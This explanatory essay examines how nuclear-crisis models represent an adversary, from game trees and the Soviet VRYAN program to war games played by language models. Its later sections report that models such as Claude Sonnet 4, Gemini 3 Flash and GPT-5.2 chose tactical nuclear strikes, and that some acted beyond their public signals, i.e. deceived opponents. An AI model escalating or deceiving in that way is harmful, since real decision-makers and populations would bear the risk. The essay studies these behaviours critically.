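Edmunds and colleagues considered Red's values the most speculative part of the model, so they varied them. When Red's attack had stalled and Red put no weight on escalation, some combinations of its other values led it to use a nuclear weapon, but none did when escalation had a weight of 0.25. Durkalec's answers implied a weight between these two, 0.171.

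The analysts also compared policies for Blue by counting how many combinations of Red's values led Red to each choice. When Blue promised never to use nuclear weapons first, Red became more aggressive late in the conflict. The share of combinations in which Red sent more troops rose by about 8 percent, and the share in which it backed down fell by the same amount. Red's use of nuclear weapons did not change. The analysts represented the promise by setting the probability of Blue's first use to zero, which assumes that Red believes the promise. If Red already expected first use only one time in a hundred, it might easily believe the promise or might ignore it.

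Some of the findings show gaps in the model. Removing Blue's low-yield submarine missile and its sea-launched cruise missile made no difference to Red. Edmunds and colleagues attribute this to a shortcoming of the tree, which leaves out whether the enemy can see a weapon being readied, and so whether Blue can signal with it.

The tree has eighty adjustable variables, even though each side can send reinforcements only once and use only one tactical nuclear weapon before the end. Edmunds and colleagues set these limits because further rounds would "expand the model exponentially".

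### Too many branches

If Red and Blue each have 30 options, one turn has 30 × 30 = 900 joint moves. Two turns have 810,000 possible sequences, and five turns have about 5.9 × 10^14. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would take nearly a week to check all the five-turn sequences. In the ten minutes a president might have, it would check about a thousandth of them. If each joint move could also turn out in three ways, depending on which weapons worked, there would be about 1.4 × 10^17 sequences, and the computer would take four and a half years.

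The number of possible chess games grows in the same way. The Spectator's *It's a knockout* credits the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot with the estimate that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2013) explains that a move by each player therefore gives about 1,000 possibilities, so a game of 40 such pairs gives 10^120 variations. No computer can search them all, so programs prune, sample and estimate.

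Pruning means dropping a branch before following it to the end. In chess, once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can safely ignore the other replies to that move. This shortcut assumes that the opponent will choose whatever hurts the program most, so it does not work for a crisis in which Red has aims of its own. Shannon also distinguished between programs that examine every move to a fixed depth and selective ones that follow only promising lines. Selective programs can miss moves that look foolish at first. If a program discards every option that immediately leaves Red worse off, it will never examine a unilateral withdrawal, or a desperate attack by a government that is about to fall.

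Sampling means following some branches at random and treating them as typical of the rest. It works well for common outcomes, but Blue's decision depends on a rare one. Suppose the true chance of full war after a limited reply is 2 percent, which is high enough that Blue should hold fire. If the program plays out the reply 100 times, there is about a 13 percent chance that no run ends in full war, and about a 40 percent chance that at most one does. With one or none, the program would estimate the risk at 1 percent or less and recommend replying. Thousands of runs would mostly solve this, provided that the 2 percent built into the program was right.

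A program can stop searching partway and estimate how good the position is with a learned evaluation, a model trained on earlier examples. How well the program plays depends heavily on the quality of that estimate. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) tested this with Obscuro, their program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to. Obscuro uses the evaluation from Stockfish, a leading engine for ordinary chess. When they gave a copy of Obscuro a crude evaluation that counted only pieces and visible squares, the original scored 82 percent against the copy.

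Stockfish's evaluation works because people and machines have played many chess games to the end. There is no comparable record of nuclear wars, so a crisis program would have to learn from simulated ones or use an expert's estimate, like the 30,000 casualties in the Livermore tree. Any evaluation can also miss a disaster just past the point where the search stops. For example, a limited reply may look like a success to a program that searches two moves ahead, but lead to full war on the third.

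### How a crisis differs from chess

In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules define every legal move, and the players take turns and agree on what counts as winning. Fog of War chess differs only in hiding part of the board, which makes the search much harder. Obscuro, a program that plays it, lists every position that fits what it has seen, usually up to a million, and at each move examines at most a few hundred of them, drawn at random. It also has to vary its play, because an opponent who could predict its moves could exploit them.

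Reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks gets complicated within a few moves. Zhang and Sandholm give an example of two positions, each reached after two moves by each player, that are linked by nine levels of "I think that you think." Obscuro doesn't follow the chain that far. It drops a position once Obscuro knows that its opponent knows that Obscuro knows the position is not the real one. This shortcut is not always sound in theory, but Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4, which is decent evidence that a program can ignore the deeper levels and still play very well. However, the evidence comes from thousands of complete games under fixed rules, and a government in a crisis could not list every position that fits its intelligence reports.

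Backward induction needs one side to see the other's move before it chooses, but in a crisis both sides may move at once. Suppose Red and Blue must decide simultaneously whether to stop or strike, and both have the payoffs that Red had earlier. Each does best by stopping if it expects the other to stop, and by striking if it expects a strike. Both stopping and both striking are therefore equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone. In a third equilibrium, each side strikes with a probability of about 0.90. *Subgame Perfection*, a lecture on game theory, also reports three equilibria for a crisis game in which neither side sees the other's move. A program can find all three, but the payoffs alone do not determine which one two frightened governments would reach.

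The payoffs are also guesses. In chess, checkmate is a loss for any player, but Red's −30 and −900 are Blue's estimates of what a foreign government cares about, and there is little evidence about real adversaries.

A crisis also differs from chess in that a false alarm or an unauthorised launch can start a war that neither leader chose. Blue's 1 percent limit has to include that risk. Suppose a limited reply puts both sides' forces on alert, and the alert carries a 0.7 percent chance of such an accident. Blue should then reply only if the chance that Red would deliberately choose full war is below about 0.3 percent. A program that searches only for Red's best move would miss the risk of an accident.

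## What the program assumes about the adversary

In the game trees, Red had one set of payoffs, saw exactly what Blue had done and carried out whatever it chose. Most adversary models contain similar simplifications, because nobody can program a whole foreign government. The usual assumptions are that the adversary has a single decision-maker with stable goals, perceives events correctly, fully controls its forces and reasons much as the programmer would, and that Blue knows its payoffs.

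After the Cold War, researchers could check some of these assumptions with the people whom American analysts had been trying to model. John Hines, a former army officer and Washington analyst, interviewed retired Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) compares their answers with American beliefs at the time. A Pentagon contractor's version of the study was first published in Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). The interviewees were often recalling events from many years earlier, and some of their accounts conflict.

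### One government, several deciders

The simplest programs represent Red, the adversary, as a single column of payoffs. By contrast, Hines's witnesses said that after Leonid Brezhnev's health collapsed in 1976, a handful of men settled Soviet defence questions among themselves, and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, accepted nearly all their recommendations unchanged. On strategy, Brezhnev relied on Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician who headed the Academy of Sciences and whom Western accounts rarely mentioned.

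Soviet leaders also disagreed about nuclear war. Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, wanted to be ready to destroy American weapons before they could be used. He insisted that any nuclear attack, even with one tactical weapon, would bring a full-scale Soviet response. Keldysh favoured missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate. His view prevailed at a meeting in 1969, but Grechko delayed or weakened such decisions for years. If an American president had considered a limited strike in that period, the risk of full war would have depended partly on which man's view determined the Soviet response.

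A program that averages Red's possible leaders can underestimate the risk of a first strike. Suppose one leader would strike first only if he was 90 percent sure that Blue was about to attack, and another would do so at 60 percent. The average of the two thresholds is 75 percent, so the program predicts no strike when Red's leaders think an attack is 70 percent likely. If there is one chance in five that the second leader is in charge, the real risk is 20 percent, and the program's advice to Blue would be too bold.

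Assuming that one mind controls Red can also make it look more hostile than it is. If Red builds far more missiles than it needs for retaliation, an analyst may infer that it plans to strike first. Hines's witnesses said that the arms industry delivered weapons the services had not requested, and that officials opposed cuts for fear of unemployment. Burr and Savranskaya note that Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, doubted that industrialists had so much influence on the size of the force. Even a smaller influence would make a program that infers Red's goals from its arsenal less reliable.

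### Payoffs that stay fixed

Programmers usually set Red's payoffs at the start of a run and don't change them. American intelligence estimates had a similar weakness. According to an essay in *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's retrospective on its Soviet analysis, the estimates almost never considered that Soviet intentions might be partly a reaction to American policy.

In the earlier example, a peaceful end was worth −30 to Red, and Red would strike first only if it was about 90 percent sure that Blue would attack. If Blue humiliated Red's leaders so badly that a peaceful end was worth −600, the threshold would fall to 75 percent. Because the program's payoffs are fixed, it underrates the danger of humiliating Red. It also leaves out the benefit to Blue of making it easier for Red to retreat. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John Kennedy secretly promised to remove American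 missiles from Turkey, although historians disagree about how much this influenced Nikita Khrushchev's decision to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba.

Policies can also change between crises. According to the interviews, Soviet leaders kept the option of preemption, a strike on an enemy that is preparing to launch, until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. That date is uncertain, because a Warsaw Pact planning document from August 1981 still included preemption among its scenarios, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was secret until 2015.

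Errors in the payoffs don't cancel out over many options, because choosing the best-scoring option favors those whose value is overestimated. Suppose ten options are equally good for Blue, and the errors in their estimated values have a standard deviation of 50 points. The top-scoring option will look, on average, about 77 points better than it is, because it is the one with the largest overestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as more options are added.

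### What Red sees

In most game trees, Red recognizes a limited strike by Blue as limited. Real governments have to work out what the other side is doing from radar tracks, photographs and agents' reports. Soviet planners saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos had fairly weak protection and were close together. An American exchange model would count this as a weakness, but Burr and Savranskaya report that the Soviet high command took it as evidence that the missiles were meant for a first strike.

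NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in November 1983. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, lists new features of Able Archer and the wider series of exercises that Soviet observers could have mistaken for war preparations. In the wider series, 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence. Able Archer used new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some participants mistakenly called B-52 bomber flights nuclear "strikes". The Advisory Board found that American officials tended to describe Able Archer as a command and control exercise, and therefore as clearly harmless.

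The program assumes that the adversary perceives every action correctly, which makes restrained actions look safer than they are. In the earlier example, a 1-in-50 chance that Red would mistake a limited reply for an all-out attack was enough to make holding fire the better choice.

Red's leaders may also be wrong about what Blue's weapons can do. The American Pershing II missile had a range of 1,800 kilometres and could not reach Moscow from its planned bases in West Germany. Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 kilometres, and the Soviets calculated that it cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes. To predict Soviet behaviour, a program would have had to use the mistaken figure of 2,500 kilometres.

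### What Red controls: Cuba in 1962

A program usually treats the move Red chooses as the move that happens. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials didn't know all the weapons the Soviets had in Cuba or how firmly Moscow controlled them. American reconnaissance found the medium-range missiles, but not the roughly one hundred tactical nuclear warheads that Soviet forces had brought to use against an invasion fleet and landing troops. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned about the warheads at a conference thirty years later.

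Kennedy's military chiefs were pressing for air strikes followed by an invasion of Cuba. A war game based on American intelligence would have shown a conventional battle with serious but limited losses, because its inventory would have given the Soviet garrison no tactical nuclear weapons. With those weapons included, some runs would have ended in the destruction of the landing force and strong pressure on Kennedy to retaliate. The program could not have found this outcome by looking further ahead if the weapons were missing from its inventory.

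The Americans also did not know that four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice charges to force one of them, B-59, to the surface. One officer aboard later recalled that the captain, out of contact with Moscow, ordered the torpedo made ready before others calmed him. Other veterans dispute this account. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess whether Khrushchev had ordered it.

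Kennedy chose a blockade and negotiation without knowing about the tactical warheads or the torpedoes. A program that assumes all the adversary's weapons are known and fully under its leaders' control would make the bolder plans look safer than they were. It could allow for both problems by varying the adversary's arsenal and adding a chance of unauthorised action.

It can be unclear how a government would control its forces after losing its leaders. The people Hines interviewed disagreed about whether the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system to launch missiles automatically after a nuclear attack, ever went into service. One general said that its developers had stopped work on the system because it was too dangerous, while others said that it existed for use in crises. If a program assumes that killing the leaders prevents retaliation, whether its advice is sound depends on which account was right.

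### An enemy who thinks like the programmer

Mirror-imaging means assuming that an adversary reasons as you do. A programmer can introduce it deliberately by copying Blue's decision rule and changing the label to Red. An expert can also introduce it by imagining what he would do in Moscow. The WOPR's self-play has the same weakness, and language models that forecast each other's moves may have it too.

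A program that removes every unwise option from Red's list cannot show Blue that Red might choose one. In September 1962, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, because this would be out of character and too risky, but the missiles were already on their way. The official responsible for the estimate later argued that the misjudgment was really Khrushchev's, since the move ended badly for him. That is a reasonable defence of the analysts' view of Soviet interests, but their forecast of what the Soviet Union would do was still wrong.

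Analysts can also go wrong by trying to avoid mirror-imaging. In 1976, the US government let Team B, a panel of outside experts, write its own estimate of Soviet aims. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with exposing mirror-imaging at the CIA and finds that the habit persists. Richard Pipes, who led the panel, argued that Soviet leaders did not share the Western belief that nuclear war would be mutual suicide. But Hines's witnesses recalled a 1968 Defence Ministry study which found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. One general remembered that Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button at a 1972 exercise and wanted Grechko to confirm that it was only a drill.

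American planners designed small nuclear strikes in the hope of controlling escalation, while Soviet officers doubted that a nuclear war could stay small for long. James Schlesinger, a former US defence secretary, told Hines that this doubt made the American plans a better deterrent. The same doubt would also have made the plans more dangerous to carry out. A programmer who gave Red the American view would understate both the plans' deterrent effect and their danger.

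On preemption, by contrast, mirror-imaging would have been fairly accurate. American war plans also included a strike on an enemy that appeared to be preparing to attack, so each side's fear of a first strike had some basis. Mirror-imaging can therefore make Red seem either too cautious or too confident, depending on where the two governments differ.

### VRYAN and the war scare of 1983

The Soviet Union had its own computer model of the balance between the superpowers. VRYAN (from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack") was a KGB program meant to warn when American superiority might tempt Washington to strike first. The name also refers to an intelligence effort that began in 1981 and sent officers abroad to look for signs of an attack.

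The Advisory Board's review gives the fullest public description of the program, partly from intelligence reports that remain secret. It held about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen because Soviet experts considered such factors decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo reportedly received results once a month. The program set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it:

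| Soviet score | Reported meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The calculated position in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The review also includes a claim that the Soviet Union would attack preemptively within weeks of that point, but censors removed the source of the claim. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores or that the program was tied to military operations.

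VRYAN assumed that the United States might attack if it got far enough ahead of the Soviet Union, and it used relative power to judge American intentions. If the score was a simple ratio, a 12.5 percent increase in American power with no change in Soviet power would have lowered it from 45 to 40. A long American economic boom could therefore have pushed the score past the threshold even if no one in Washington had become more willing to start a war. The program's weights may have corrected for this, but they have never been published.

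The Board suspected that Soviet leaders trusted the program partly because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. Its results may also have seemed plausible because the Soviet Union really was falling behind. American simulations that imitated VRYAN suggested that Soviet forces caught by surprise could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their plans required.

The intelligence effort and at least some of the fear behind it are well established. According to a history in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's archive, a KGB estimate made in early 1981 with the help of a computer program concluded that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. The KGB chairman, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, in a speech quoted in the History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*.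 The CIA (1997) judged that genuine fear explained the alarm better than Soviet disinformation did, while the National Security Archive concluded that the alarm was both real and propaganda.

VRYAN's role in the events of November 1983 is much less certain. The Advisory Board believed the scare was real and that American actions might have put relations "on a hair trigger". Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that the warning effort was far from operational during Able Archer. He traces most of the evidence for a near-war to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain and retold the story in several books. Historians who use Warsaw Pact archives tend to find less alarm than those who rely on Western papers, although the KGB's archives remain largely closed.

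Andropov's statements support both sides. According to the Board, he told a KGB conference in late May 1981 that the new American administration was actively preparing for war and that a first strike was possible. Miles quotes him telling the head of East German intelligence that July that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. He may have exaggerated to motivate his officers, or been unsure. A program that gave him one fixed belief would contradict one of these statements.

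### An adversary who knows about the model

An adversary can also exploit a model deliberately. Soviet theorists called this reflexive control, which the mathematical psychologist Vladimir Lefebvre developed in the 1960s. One side works out how the other makes decisions, then supplies information that leads it to choose, apparently freely, what the first side wants. The Cuban deployment used deception of this kind. Soviet planners named the operation after an Arctic river and issued winter clothing to some of the troops. Diplomats assured Washington that the weapons were defensive, which fitted what American analysts already believed.

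Suppose Blue thinks there is a 5 percent chance that Red is planning an attack, and that Red would disperse its mobile missiles 90 percent of the time before an attack and 10 percent of the time otherwise. Seeing a dispersal should then raise Blue's estimate to about 32 percent. If Red learns this and starts bluffing, so that it disperses missiles 60 percent of the time when it is not planning an attack, the correct estimate falls to about 7 percent. A program that keeps the old figures would still give 32 percent, so Red could frighten Blue into a concession by dispersing its missiles.

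Deception can also frighten an adversary by accident. The Advisory Board cites an FBI finding that American agencies had used double agents to give Soviet intelligence material that the Soviets could read as a sign that the United States planned to strike first. The Board doesn't claim that this material reached VRYAN, but the KGB was collecting such signs at the time.

An adversary may change its behaviour without deceiving anyone. If Red learns that Blue's program advises holding fire whenever the risk of full war exceeds 1 percent, Red can visibly put its forces on alert and raise the real risk above that level. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described a similar problem, arguing that patterns in past behaviour can break down when a government bases policy on them. Keeping the program secret helps only until someone leaks it or infers its rules from Blue's conduct. Publishing the rules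 might deter Red from starting a crisis, but Red would also learn the limits.

A programmer can look for a prediction that would remain true after Red learned it, which is an equilibrium in the sense used earlier. Relying on such a prediction protects Blue against some manipulation, but it assumes that Red calculates well and that both sides settle on the same equilibrium.

### Explicit and hidden models

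Defenders of adversary models reply that leaders always act on some image of the opponent, and that a written one is easier to criticise than one in a president's head. Hines's account of Washington in the 1980s supports them. As he learned more about the Soviet Union, he became less sure that he could predict its leaders, but most of his colleagues had a settled view and looked for evidence of it. He once argued that Soviet planners were improving their conventional forces so that they could win without nuclear weapons. Some officials wrongly took him to mean that Moscow was preparing to start a conventional war.

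Analysts can run an explicit model with several adversaries. For its automated war game, RAND wrote alternative sets of rules for the Soviet leadership and called them "Ivans". The Advisory Board recommended something similar for intelligence estimates, which it said should give each plausible explanation of Soviet behaviour, its probability, and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Soviet fear is real, and score the harm from ignoring real fear at 1,000 and the harm from unnecessary precautions at 50. The expected harm is 200 from ignoring the fear (20 percent of 1,000) and 40 from taking precautions (80 percent of 50), so precautions are better even though the fear is probably not real.

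During Able Archer, American officers in Europe saw some Soviet forces go on higher alert and did not respond in kind. The Board thought they had acted correctly, but from instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet alert might mean.

An explicit model of the adversary is better than an unstated one only if people who disagree with its assumptions can see them, change them and report how the advice changes. VRYAN had thousands of written weights, but few people could question them, and its single score may have made a crude theory of American behaviour look scientific.

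### Russia as a set of weights

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe 2026) describes a small version of this approach, which George Mason University's National Security Institute tried in November 2025. ChatGPT 4.0, already an older model, played Russia in a war game against fifteen military representatives from twelve NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in waters near Svalbard where Norway controls economic activity. The game did not involve a nuclear exchange.

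The prompt gave the AI a weighted list of national priorities and institutions, with the most weight on Vladimir Putin's regime. It also penalised escalation by averaging the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and domestic instability. Some weights could change during play; the defence ministry's, for example, rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. The AI had to produce a single Russian decision in each of five turns, and a gamemaster checked its output only for obvious errors. The NATO players had thirty minutes to reach a majority decision.

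The players and four outside experts on Russia found much of the AI's behaviour recognisable. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, and released staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. The NATO players disagreed over whether to keep pressing or hold back. Wolfe concludes that such an opponent could help test an alliance's cohesion.

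The reviewers also found the simulated Russia too calm and efficient. The AI never made a direct nuclear threat or took a disproportionate step, and it showed none of the delays, corruption or distorted reporting that hamper real Russian operations. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the escalation penalty and partly to language models' tendency towards reasonable, consensus-style answers. The prompt specified how much weight Putin's regime had but included little about his temperament or appetite for risk.

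Averaging the three risks may also have produced odd incentives. If the chance of NATO retaliation were 90 percent and the other two risks were 15 percent each, the average would be 40 percent, but the 90 percent risk alone might deter a real government. The adjustments of 0.1 were too small to change the AI's behaviour much, and some players thought it kept applying pressure whatever NATO did. A planner who relied on this game could therefore underestimate the danger of provoking Russia and wrongly conclude that restraint achieves nothing.

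The AI also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Poland does not buy, and justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a maritime treaty that does not provide for one. The Latvian representative noticed the treaty error during play.

Nobody could compare the AI's decisions with what Moscow would have done, so the evidence for its realism is the judgment of the players and experts after one game. Their criticism was still specific enough to improve the next version. For instance, the prompt listed the institutions and their weights, so reviewers could see that it left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which carries out many of the covert operations the game was meant to include.

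## Nuclear crises played by language models

In Wolfe's game, ChatGPT played Russia against people. Researchers have also let language models play both sides of a nuclear crisis, so that an entire war can run without a human decision. The models don't need a table of payoffs, because the programmer describes a leader, a country and a crisis in words, and the model writes what the leader does next. Its choices depend on that description and on its training, so nobody can know in advance how much weight it will give to a lost province or a destroyed city.

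### How a language model becomes a player

A language model on its own retains nothing from one request to the next, so the surrounding program has to supply everything the player needs each turn. The prompt usually contains a role, a profile of the state and its forces, the current situation, a list of permitted actions and a record of earlier turns. It also sets the format of the answer so that the program can pick out the action.

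The model writes its reasoning and names an action from a list. The program then works out the result, adds it to the record and sends the next prompt. Saying that a language model "chose" a nuclear strike means that its answer named that action. The record is the model's only memory, so if the programmer shows it only five past turns, it can't notice a pattern longer than that.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind. It tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base lacks the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. In each simulation, one model played all eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. The nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear attack, and GPT-3.5,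 as adjudicator, summarised the consequences. The prompt stated that actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation.

All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even in runs that began without a conflict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Because the same model played every nation in a run, the study could not show how different models would act against each other.

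### Payne's crisis game

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Newer versions have since replaced all three. Each pair played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and its president is young, Harvard-educated, cautious and afraid of looking weak. State Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions, and its premier is cunning, unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. The seven scenarios include a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals, a feared first strike and a threat to overthrow the government.

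Each player chose from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave every option a value, but the players saw only the descriptions:

| Part of the ladder | Options | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | Symbolic gesture (−5) to complete surrender (−95) |
| Status quo | 1 | All forces return to their pre-crisis positions (0) |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | Formal protest (3) to all-out conventional war (100) |
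| Nuclear signals and threats | 4 | Announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" (125) to targeting the opponent's forces (350) |
| Nuclear strikes and strategic threats | 5 | One tactical strike (450) to a final warning before a strategic attack (950) |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | Attack on the capital and population centres (1000) |

Each turn had three steps. In the reflection step, the model assessed the crisis, its opponent's honesty and its own abilities. It then forecast the opponent's next action. Finally, it issued a public signal of its intended action and chose a private action, which could differ from the signal. The program passed the text of each step to the next, and the model had to explain how its action fitted its forecast.

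Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's signal or action until the turn ended. A signal could therefore mislead an opponent only on later turns. Each player had a record of the opponent's signals and actions over the last five turns. Large nuclear escalations that went beyond what a player had signaled stayed in memory longer. They lost about 15 percent of their weight per turn, so about half remained after four turns.

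The program also caused accidents. When a player chose an option at 125 or above, there was a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three rungs higher. The chance depended on how the player had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the player whose action had changed learned that it was an accident.

### Frequent nuclear use and no concessions

Every game included nuclear signalling by at least one side. The three models differed more in how far they went beyond that:

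| Model | Tactical use (450 or higher) | Strategic threat (850 or higher) | Strategic war (1000) | Wins against the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 8 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 6 of 12 |

Each percentage is a share of 14, because each model played 12 games against rivals and both sides of one game against itself. Claude crossed the tactical threshold 12 times, Gemini 11 times and GPT-5.2 nine times.

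Early in a crisis, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At escalation values from 200 to 500, its actions went beyond its signals 70 percent of the time. It often escalated to threatening cities, but never to strategic war. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, and it described its unpredictability as an asset. The prompt may have encouraged this, since any model playing Beta, one of the two countries, was told to be unpredictable, and Claude wrote similar lines in that role. Payne replies that each model played both countries and kept its distinctive habits in each.

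No player chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest option they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which they picked 45 times, in about 7 percent of decisions. Payne does not count this as accommodation. That seems a little strict, because a side that has just taken territory has to give it up to return to its pre-crisis position.

Opponents seldom backed down after nuclear threats. After 268 nuclear-level actions (125 or higher), the opponent de-escalated on the next turn 25 percent of the time. Payne reports a lower rate for actions at the tactical threshold and above, 18 percent in one passage and 4 cases out of 28 in another. His essay on the study gives 25 percent as the rate for tactical weapons, which is too high by either count. These low rates don't establish that the threats had no effect, because that depends on how often opponents de-escalated after conventional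 attacks. If they did so 10 percent of the time, 25 percent after a nuclear threat would be a substantial improvement, but if they did so 40 percent of the time, nuclear threats would have made matters worse.

### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the prompt gave a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The difference hardly affected Claude's or Gemini's average action, but GPT-5.2 played like another model:

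| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of its actions | 78 | 200 |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Reached the tactical threshold | 17% | 100% |
| Wins against the other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In the mineral race, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", launched a tactical nuclear strike and won. In the games without a deadline, it had often described its worsening position accurately and still held back.

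Payne suggests that the restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Raters tend to prefer peaceful answers, so the model might avoid escalation until defeat is certain. This is a reasonable guess, but Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can test it. Even when GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical strikes under pressure, it specified military targets and excluded population centres.

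The deadline may not fully explain the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also tended to have more desperate prompts. In the first-strike prompt, failure to act preemptively "means certain destruction", and in the regime prompt, "all options must be considered". Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. Two results still suggest that the deadline mattered. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in the mineral race, where the country's survival was not at stake. It also de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, even though the prompt called for a preemptive strike.

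### Forecasts that failed at the end

The models usually predicted their opponents' moves fairly well. Claude's predictions landed within 50 points of the actual move 66 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 percent and Gemini's 51 percent. But a 50-point margin is wide on the lower rungs, which are close together, so a forecast of a formal protest (3) counts as correct when the opponent sends troops across the border (50).

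The worst forecasting errors came when GPT-5.2 dropped its restraint near a deadline. In the mineral race, Claude noted that GPT-5.2's actions had matched its signals perfectly for five turns. The memory panel also covered five turns. Claude predicted another conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon that turn. In the standoff scenario, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened major cities and won.

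Gemini made a similar mistake in the regime scenario. It predicted that its nuclear superiority would deter GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons, and that GPT-5.2 would mobilise its conventional forces instead. But GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes.

The opponents could have seen the danger by using backward induction. A reputation for restraint is useful only if there are later turns, so a player who is losing has little reason to protect it at the end. The 18 turns of restraint that Payne counts in the regime scenario were therefore weak evidence about the nineteenth. The forecasters sometimes mentioned this danger in their reasoning but still predicted restraint. A government would face the same difficulty with an adversary that had backed down in every previous crisis, except that the government might not know which turn was the last.

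### Where the 95 percent comes from

Most readers first learned of this study through the figure of 95 percent. The news site Common Dreams ran the headline *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), states that the models chose to deploy nuclear weapons in 95 percent of scenarios.

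Some of the confusion starts with the paper, where Payne uses the same percentage for two different things. The overview of results gives 95 percent as the share of games with nuclear signalling by both sides. A later discussion of the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945, gives it as the share with tactical nuclear use. The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the first meaning in its headline but quotes Payne giving the second, so journalists who linked the number to tactical weapons had a source for it.

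The 95 percent figure is a share of games and should not be applied to models or decisions. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* correctly explains that at least one player used a tactical weapon in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) says all the models used tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all simulations, but GPT-5.2 used them in 64 percent of its games, and in only one of the six times it played without a deadline.

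Counting both players in every game, 32 of 42 (76 percent) crossed the threshold, but a much smaller share of decisions did. Payne counts 28 actions at 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. The final turns, which this count leaves out, could add at most one such action per player, or 42 in all. If his count is complete, at most 70 of the 658 decisions (about 11 percent) were at 450 or higher.

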